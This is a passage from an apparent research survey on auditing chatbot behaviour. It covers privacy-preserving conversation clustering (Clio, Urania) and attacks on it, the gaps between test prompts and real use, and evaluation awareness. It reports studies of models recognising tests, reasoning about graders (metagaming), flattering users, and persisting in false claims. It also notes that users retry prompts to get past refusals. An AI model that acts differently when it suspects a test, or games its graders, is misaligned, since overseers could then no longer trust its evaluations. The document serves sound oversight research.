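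One confirmed case of a chatbot writing a macro that wipes a user's spreadsheet is enough to justify a test for ambiguous requests to delete data. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened otherwise when they claim that a chatbot harmed a certain number of people, or when they have to choose between two remedies by how much harm each would prevent.

Transcripts can show that users usually ask for validation before they receive it, but not how much the asking changes the reply. Researchers can test that by changing the user's message and rerunning the chatbot from the same point. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used this method on conversations about mental health. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user's message before it to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies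 were much less concerning on average. Replacing the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one also improved its next reply, though by less.

Researchers can't replay a conversation with a real user to see how a different reply would have affected them. They have to compare groups of users instead. Anthropic names randomised trials as work still to be done, along with user interviews and analysis across several conversations.

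## How millions of conversations are summarised without being read by people

Sharma and colleagues described how Claude's worst conversations unfolded by reading summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the transcripts. Clio, the tool that produced those summaries, is the best documented of several that AI companies use for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published most of its prompts and settings in *Clio* and estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

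### One conversation through Clio

Suppose a tenant called Dana Kessler writes to Claude: "I rent 14 Mill Lane. There's black mould in my son's bedroom and my landlord, Mr Harris, ignores me. Help me write to him." Claude drafts a letter and adds, wrongly, that she can stop paying rent until he acts. She asks for a firmer tone, and the conversation ends after Claude revises the letter.

If Dana's conversation is in Clio's random sample, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, receives the transcript and questions about it. Each answer is a *facet*. One standard question is what the user's overall request was, with an instruction to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. The answer might be "to write a letter asking a landlord to deal with mould". Another facet is the language, and ordinary code counts the messages. Claude's bad advice about rent is already missing at this stage, because the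 question was only about what Dana wanted.

A second model turns the answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so Dana's request ends up close to one about a landlord and a broken boiler. Clio then groups the embeddings with an algorithm called *k-means*. It starts with *k* points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because knowing them would help abusers work out how much traffic they could generate without forming their own cluster.

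Suppose Clio groups Dana's request into a cluster of 140. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, but this one is big enough. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 closest answers from outside it. It writes a two-sentence summary and a short name that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours, such as "Write complaint letters to landlords about repairs". Dana's answer has about a one in three chance of being among the 50 taken from the cluster.

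Next, a model rates the summary's privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it identifies nobody. Clio removes clusters that score below 3.

Finally, Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. There can be thousands of clusters, too many for one prompt, so it proposes broader headings for batches of about 40. It then merges duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to a heading, and renames the headings to fit their contents. An analyst might find Dana's cluster under "Help with housing problems", with its size and a breakdown by language.

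### How accurate the summaries are

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude being evasive, both when writing the test conversations and when analysing them.

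These tests were easier than real use in one respect, because Clio already had the list of correct topics for the last step. Claude also wrote the conversations that it then sorted, and real conversations are probably messier. In a check of real conversations, people compared 200 transcripts with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where they left out some requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

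These figures are all about topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests never validated facets that require judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which matter most for studying how models behave. If a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find some fault, however small, in every one. The naming prompt makes this worse because it slightly favours names that clearly describe harm. Claude may then label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement "uncritical sycophancy".

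Cluster sizes are also unstable. A second run on the same data produces different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its answers can split one behaviour across several clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", to measure how common each behaviour is, and using clusters to see what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues did roughly this, taking their rates from a grader's ratings and their descriptions from clusters.

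### Fixed categories and worsening moods

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) used automated classification, in which a model assigns each message to a category. Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with the next, but they can't reveal a kind of use that nobody put on the list. They can also be very broad. Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that identified 25 high-level categories of use in 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine. Clio finds thousands of clusters in a large sample, so it can separate letters to landlords from other letters.

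The OpenAI method that starts from a user's worsening mood looks for failures directly. A model rates the severity of each problem it finds from 0 to 7, and software groups similar problems together. In one case that Sheahan describes, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it had been centred. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, then repeatedly insisted there was no sign of a recent one in the user's area. A cluster called "Incorrect information about recent events" would have left out the most worrying part, which is that ChatGPT wouldn't back down. OpenAI could publish this detail because it released paraphrased accounts of single conversations, which Clio is designed never to do.

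To check the method, Sheahan compared the problems it found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It picked up differences that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial and making fewer untrue statements. Results depend on the model doing the judging. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1.

Conversations in which the mood worsens are about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, so they are worth checking first, but checking only them would miss many violations. If they made up a tenth of all conversations, they would contain only about 18% of the conversations with violations, because the other conversations are so much more numerous. This method would miss Dana's conversation, for example, because she left satisfied with her letter even though she had the wrong idea about her rent.

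### Do the summaries leak private details?

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees have no access to raw conversations in research runs. A different version of Clio, used to enforce the company's rules, can link results to individual accounts. It has no minimum cluster sizes or privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can open conversations that it flags. The privacy claims that follow apply only to the research version.

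Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage of an analysis of 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the transcripts contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. No cluster summary scored below 4 on the five-point privacy scale. A language model assigned these scores, and it was right on 98% of a deliberately difficult set of 1,237 examples. The researchers had made about half of these examples by adding invented private details to clean summaries.

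In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested a cruder kind of summary. He planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings, known as canaries, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. The summaries leaked at least one canary from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Each summary quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, and the risk to any one user was fairly low.

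When Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and added a filter for identifying strings, the leaks fell to zero and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The zero overstates how well the filter works, because its rules included patterns for the planted strings. The filter would not have caught a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup on January 15th". The figure of 50 out of 52 also does not apply to Clio, which instructs its models not to pass on names and never gives the summarising model the original messages.

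Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) posed a more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and simulated an attacker who knows a little about a target and adds their own conversations to the data. With Claude models running the copy, an attacker who knew the target's age, sex and one symptom could name the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output. In a larger test with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack recovered the disease in only 2% of cases, but it was right every time it gave an answer. The researchers ran these attacks without Clio's final privacy audit. When they tested that kind of audit separately, it missed major leaks.

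Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers such an attack impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. The added conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. The sampling is probably the strongest of these protections. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and a study draws 250,000 from one month, each conversation has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being picked.

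Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the clusters of three studies. They identified no one, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues correctly object that the audit didn't test their attack, because the specialists worked only from published results and couldn't add conversations. The audit is good evidence that a curious reader can't identify Dana from published clusters, but it provides little evidence about someone who adds conversations in advance.

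### A mathematical guarantee

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, so nobody can calculate how often they will fail. *Differential privacy* replaces this with a mathematical limit. An analysis is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation hardly changes the chance of any possible result. Dana's landlord could then learn almost nothing from the results about whether her conversation was in the data. Formally, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of results *E*,

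Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

where *M* is the analysis, ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget* and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero and ε at 0.04, including Dana's conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. With ε at 5, it could make one up to 148 times more likely.

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a pipeline with this guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), a later paper on such methods, describes it as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania adds random noise when placing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. It takes a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model labels each conversation with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. For Dana's conversation, these might be "housing", "law"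 and "letters". Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model can't reveal Dana's name because it never receives anything she wrote.

At the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, the noise changes each keyword count by about 5 on average, so a keyword that applies to only 3 conversations may be lost, while one that applies to 100 will not be. The researchers measured the loss on a public collection of conversations by checking how many topics from an ordinary Clio-like pipeline also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each budget below is the total for cluster centres, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

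| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strictest, so the stronger guarantee lost over 90% of the topics. The weakest setting kept most of them but guaranteed almost no privacy, because a privacy budget of 17 allows one conversation to make a result up to 24 million times more likely. That figure is a limit on the worst case, and actual leaks may be far smaller.

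The remaining summaries were also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary pipeline put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model that compared the two sets of summaries still preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, which is a reason to be careful about using language models as graders.

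Much stronger privacy guarantees are possible with large samples and simple questions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to analyse 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They didn't look at any images or prompts, and they kept the total privacy budget to 0.04. They could report, for example, that nearly 80% of the conversations in their social and viral clusters involved pictures of people. But because of the noise, they couldn't precisely compare how wordy prompts were between categories.

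Both Google studies protect each conversation separately, although people usually have many. If Dana had 100 conversations in the image study, the privacy guarantee for all of them together would weaken to a budget of 4, which means that including them could make a result about 55 times more likely. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

### What researchers lose

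Minimum cluster sizes protect the privacy of people with unusual problems by removing their conversations from the results. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about ten times in a sample of a million. Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, which would remove this failure even if the software had grouped all ten cases correctly. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so the cases might instead appear under a label about something else. After the Imperial College audit, the company said it would raise its minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more of the rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

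Clio also cannot show patterns in one person's use over time. Suppose Dana returns every evening for a month and lets Claude decide how to deal with her landlord, her employer and her sister. Each conversation might look like a mild case of dependence, and only the whole series would show how much she relied on Claude. Clio assigns each conversation to a cluster separately, and each of Anthropic's studies draws a new random sample. Following people over months would require linking their conversations, which would make those people easier to identify. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting such research.

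Clio does much better with patterns that many accounts share. The version used for enforcement found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because they don't have access to Claude's conversations, though they can run Clio's published prompts on public chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, and Anthropic ran the analyses and gave them only the aggregated results. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in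 over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested.

None of the three groups could check a label against the conversation it described. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection whose chats they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's teams avoid such errors by rewording their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers couldn't do this because each new set of results needed another privacy review. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

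## How real prompts and settings differ from those in tests

A common objection to controlled experiments is that test inputs look nothing like what users send. Wang and colleagues distinguish three parts of ecological validity (content, task and environment), and a test can get one right and another wrong. For example, a researcher who copies a real user's message into the API has realistic content in an unrealistic environment.

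### What people type

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of 520 and 400 harmful requests. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity was measured by the distinctive words that prompts share and by how close their embeddings are. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 for shared words and 0.19 for embeddings, while the similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was only about 0.06 on both measures.

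Some of that gap is a difference in subject. Nearly all benchmark prompts ask for something harmful, while ordinary users ask about code, homework and holidays. Two real queries picked at random may differ as much as a benchmark prompt and a real query do, but Kaur gives no figure for this. Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. To find out, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

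Prompts with the same aim can also be worded very differently. To take an invented example, a test prompt about reading someone else's text messages might be "Write instructions for secretly reading another person's text messages." A real user might type "my bf left his ipad here, it used to show his texts but now it wants a code?? can i get round it without him getting a notification". The first states the offence outright, so a model could learn to refuse it from the wording alone. The second is chatty and never describes what the user is doing as wrong, so a model that refuses the first might help with the second. The first also looks like a test, which may change how a model responds.

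Benchmarks also often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. The standard correction for this similarity divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

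Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't make a test representative. If a model fails only on a type of message that the test leaves out, it can pass any number of test prompts and still fail on much of its real traffic. Kaur argues that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester can defend an assumption about how the test prompts relate to real ones.

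Harmless requests also differ from test prompts. Tests of story writing tend to use short, fixed prompts such as film synopses. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) extracted 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users let researchers publish in return for free access. The median request was 114 words long, after the researchers dropped prompts of under 20 words.

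After ChatGPT refused a sensitive request, these users sent the same text again as their next prompt 17% of the time, and for the average user about 36% of such retries got past the refusal. A test that sends each prompt once would record the first refusal but miss any retry that succeeded.

### Requests spread over several messages

Many tests consist of single messages, but people often build up a request over several. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives the made-up example of someone who asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds a limit of $900 and good Linux support, then rejects a suggestion and asks which of the others is better. The last message doesn't mention the budget, Linux or travel, so a tester who sent it alone would be testing a different request.

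Tannenbaum looked for this pattern in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection from recruited participants. All had at least two user messages. Simple keyword rules detected nine kinds of requirements, such as a price, a place or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, at least one kind appeared in an earlier message but not in the last one. Among conversations with five or more user messages, the share was over 70% in both collections.

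The last message also contained only about 36% of the different content words the user had typed, mostly because one message is shorter than several. A random selection of the same number of words would have contained almost as many. The finding about requirements is more useful, though keyword rules can't show whether a user still cared about an earlier requirement. Tannenbaum didn't rerun any of the messages, so it isn't clear how much the missing history would have changed the replies.

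Earlier messages may matter less for some subjects. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 171 prompts about security or privacy in 100 WildChat conversations and judged that only 10 of them (5.8%) depended on what came before. This is compatible with Tannenbaum's result, because that study counted only last messages, which have the most history behind them, and because a message can make sense on its own while leaving out relevant details such as the user's budget.

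Sometimes even the whole conversation doesn't include a prompt's earlier versions. When Deshmukh and colleagues traced revised story prompts back to their closest earlier versions, 94.2% of those versions were in a different conversation, because the users had opened a new chat and tried again.

### Simulated users

Researchers who want to test long conversations cheaply often have a second language model play the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of these simulators with real WildChat users. The researchers gave each simulator real users' goals to pursue with an assistant. A model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers compared how the two groups were spread across the clusters, using a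 score that is zero when the distributions are identical.

| Comparison | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with other real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Simulated users with real users | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.66 |

Real users resembled each other much more than even the best simulator resembled them. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, but it rarely produced the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out. Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

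Using simulated customers instead of people affects test results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The researchers kept the agent the same and had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The participants were paid to follow written instructions, so real customers may be even harder for the agent to help.

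Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had failed certain shopping tasks in all five attempts with a simulated user succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at them with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably accounts for some of the first gap, because an agent will tend to do better on new attempts at tasks picked because it failed them five times in a row, but chance is a less convincing explanation for the second. Changing the model that simulated the user also raised the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

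### What counts as success

A test can use realistic messages and still give the model a task unlike those in real conversations. SafetyBench, which developers cite as evidence of safety, consists of multiple-choice questions. A model can pick the safe answer from a list and still respond badly to a frightened or manipulative user.

The scoring can be unrealistic as well. τ-bench scores an agent automatically, mainly by checking whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues asked the people playing customers whether the agent had succeeded. They said yes in 70.6% of the cases the benchmark scored as failures. In 33% of those it scored as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The customers' judgments can be wrong, since they may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong booking. But the benchmark allows only one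 correct final state, and it gives a partly finished task the same score as a complete failure. A developer who wants satisfied customers and correct records would need both measures.

### Different months and places

A test made from real prompts can also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divided English WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 by period, type of user and location. It compared 192 pairs of these groups using MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two sets of text are alike and close to 0 when they are not. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different types of user 0.61, and those from different places 0.05.

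The researchers then trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. GPT-4o judged whether each model's replies were better than those of a model trained on prompts from the test group. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse their replies were. The loss rate depended on the type of mismatch. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while those trained on prompts from another type of user or another place lost almost 90%.

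A few heavy users may account for much of the result for places. Heavy users of WildChat often resend the same template with small changes. If one of them supplied much of a city's traffic, the model trained on that city's data would have seen near-copies of the test prompts. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The study is better evidence that prompts vary than that this variation makes current commercial models fail. Still, a tester who wants to estimate behaviour in ordinary use would have to keep replacing the prompts and draw them from the places where people use the product.

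### The API and the chatbot

Even realistic prompts can give different results depending on how they reach the model. Wang and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026 and found an average gap of 3.4 points between the API and the chat interface. They sent each question five times by each route, with the two routes seconds apart, and turned off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools.

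Some gaps were much larger than the average. One benchmark tests sycophancy by describing a personal dispute in two versions, with the blame reversed, and counting how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API than in the chat interface, so a researcher using the API would have thought it much less sycophantic than the chatbot people use. The systems' rankings also differed between the two routes, with an average correlation of 0.52 across the benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was weakest where scores were close together, as on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it was 0.11. Repeated attempts at a question agreed 94.8% of the time in the chat interface and 96.9% through the API.

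An obvious possible cause is the hidden system prompt that companies add to their chatbots. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of these prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbot but hardly affected accuracy. The average gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect on accuracy in a smaller test, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Otherwise, the cause must be something outsiders can't see or control, such as a different version of the model or extra processing.

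Real accounts can differ further from test settings because many chatbots remember things about their users. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers had people paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies could differ from those a model gives to the same questions without any personal history. Their own 3.4-point gap excludes this effect because they had switched memory off.

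Testing through the API instead of the chat interface can also distort a comparison between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, with a language model playing the user. They rated how strongly ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 flattered the user, reinforced delusions, raised the emotional stakes or gave harmful advice. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o scored three times as high as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o's score was almost twice as high as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5's was slightly lower. An API test would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from one model to the next.

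There were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and the two human graders' scores correlated only moderately (0.41). The API also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results when they tested the same API model two months apart.

### What unrealistic prompts are still good for

Experimenters can accept most of this evidence, because much of it concerns how often something happens rather than what causes it. When Lynch and colleagues changed one sentence in a grading prompt, both versions used the same artificial transcripts, so the artificiality couldn't explain the difference in results. An API that raised every score by three points would likewise leave the difference between two conditions unchanged.

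Comparing two conditions doesn't cancel out the error from an unrealistic feature if that feature affects them differently. Using the API made ChatGPT-4o look worse and ChatGPT-5 look better, so both errors shifted the comparison in ChatGPT-5's favour. The size of an effect may also differ between tests and real use. A warning about retraining might have a large effect in a short test prompt and almost none in the middle of a long conversation about a spreadsheet.

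One solution is to run experiments on a random sample of real prompts, so that the average effect applies to the traffic the sample represents. Replaying whole conversations would also preserve the earlier messages. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* reran WildChat users' questions on current models, several times each, because the original replies came from outdated models.

Preparing real material for a test can remove what made it realistic. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and finance, then used GPT-4o to turn those that asked for advice into general questions. This made the questions easy to compare but removed personal circumstances that might have changed the right answer. Deshmukh and colleagues preserved more of the original. They identified the kinds of changes that users make to their story prompts, such as replacing a character or moving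 the setting, and had a model make similar changes to other real prompts. On a combined measure of how much the prompts and the resulting stories changed, these edits were an average distance of 0.15 from the users' own, compared with 0.28 when the model was just told to make small, varied edits.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

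## Whether models act differently when they recognise a test

Unrealistic prompts can also produce misleading results because the model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Discussions of it often conflate three claims: that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, that it reasons about being in a test when nobody has raised the subject, and that this awareness changes what it does. The first claim could easily be true of a model without the others being true. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

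### Telling tests from real use when asked

The simplest check is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an upper bound of about 0.92 for people.

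*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The scores depend partly on which models wrote the transcripts. Every model checked rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a study that took its real conversations mostly from Claude would make tests look easier to spot.

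Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.2, using its transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations and from traditional tests. The tests included tests for scheming, impossible coding tasks that show whether a model will cheat, and mathematics competition questions. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then read each full transcript and classified it as an evaluation or a real conversation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

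Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Williams and colleagues found that the real conversations the detector misclassified as tests were mostly ones in which users were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. The detector was arguably right about the first group, since those users were also testing ChatGPT.

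Li and colleagues treat results like these as an upper bound. A model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't spot one unprompted, and even a model that can may never consider the question unless someone asks. The detector had also read the whole transcript, including replies that GPT-5.2 hadn't yet written when it first had to decide how to act.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

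Some researchers look inside the model instead of asking it. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from real ones, and concluded that the model represents the difference internally.

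Devbunova objected in March 2026 that such probes may only be detecting the format of a question. Test prompts are usually in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while real prompts are usually chatty, so a probe can sort them correctly by format alone. She therefore varied format and purpose separately, in a two-by-two design. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real chat prompts as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a test called MuTual as chatty test prompts. She trained a standard probe on only the two usual groups, benchmark questions and real chat, and a second probe on all four. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as tests.

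| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Chatty test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the prompts' format almost perfectly and didn't depend on where the prompts came from. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups of prompts she trained the probe on. Tone can't explain it either, because the probe classified almost no real prompts as tests when they were rewritten in formal, academic language.

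The second probe has probably learned to recognise MuTual rather than tests in general, because it catches the first line of every MuTual dialogue, and those lines contain little to suggest a test. Devbunova also used only linear probes on one fairly small model (8 billion parameters), and says her results don't show that models lack evaluation awareness.

Her objection is a good reason to distrust probes trained in the standard way, but it doesn't weaken the results from asking models directly. If a model behaves better whenever it is given an exam-style question, the test result will be misleading even if the model recognised only the format. Sensitivity to format would also affect real users who paste in their homework.

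### Reasoning about a test unprompted

Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 considered, unprompted, that it might be in a test. They had a monitoring model search its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before a reply, for explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The monitor found such reasoning in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. It found none in capability tests, although the detector had recognised nearly all of those when asked.

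A second monitor flagged *metagaming*, reasoning about the process that oversees or grades the model. This was much more common, at 62% to 76% of samples in the alignment tests and 0.12% in production. A model can reason about what a grader will reward without stating that it is in a test, so the narrower measure misses much of the relevant reasoning.

Rates of explicit evaluation awareness vary widely between models and tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, an experiment on 15 models, found that the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of them. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since found a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

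A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstruction step rewards descriptions that carry information about the activations. The researchers then used the first copy to describe activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test.

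By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The descriptions often contain false details, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as the model's actual level of suspicion. Some of the descriptions they counted also showed little more than recognition of a format, such as a remark that a task resembled a well-known programming benchmark. The percentages are more useful for comparisons. They fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests whose prompts the researchers made more realistic, though some of the falls were small enough to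 be due to chance.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested tended to refuse more often and score higher on safety. This correlation may be confounded, because a crude test scenario could make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to refuse. Researchers therefore need to vary the model's recognition of the test while keeping the scenario the same.

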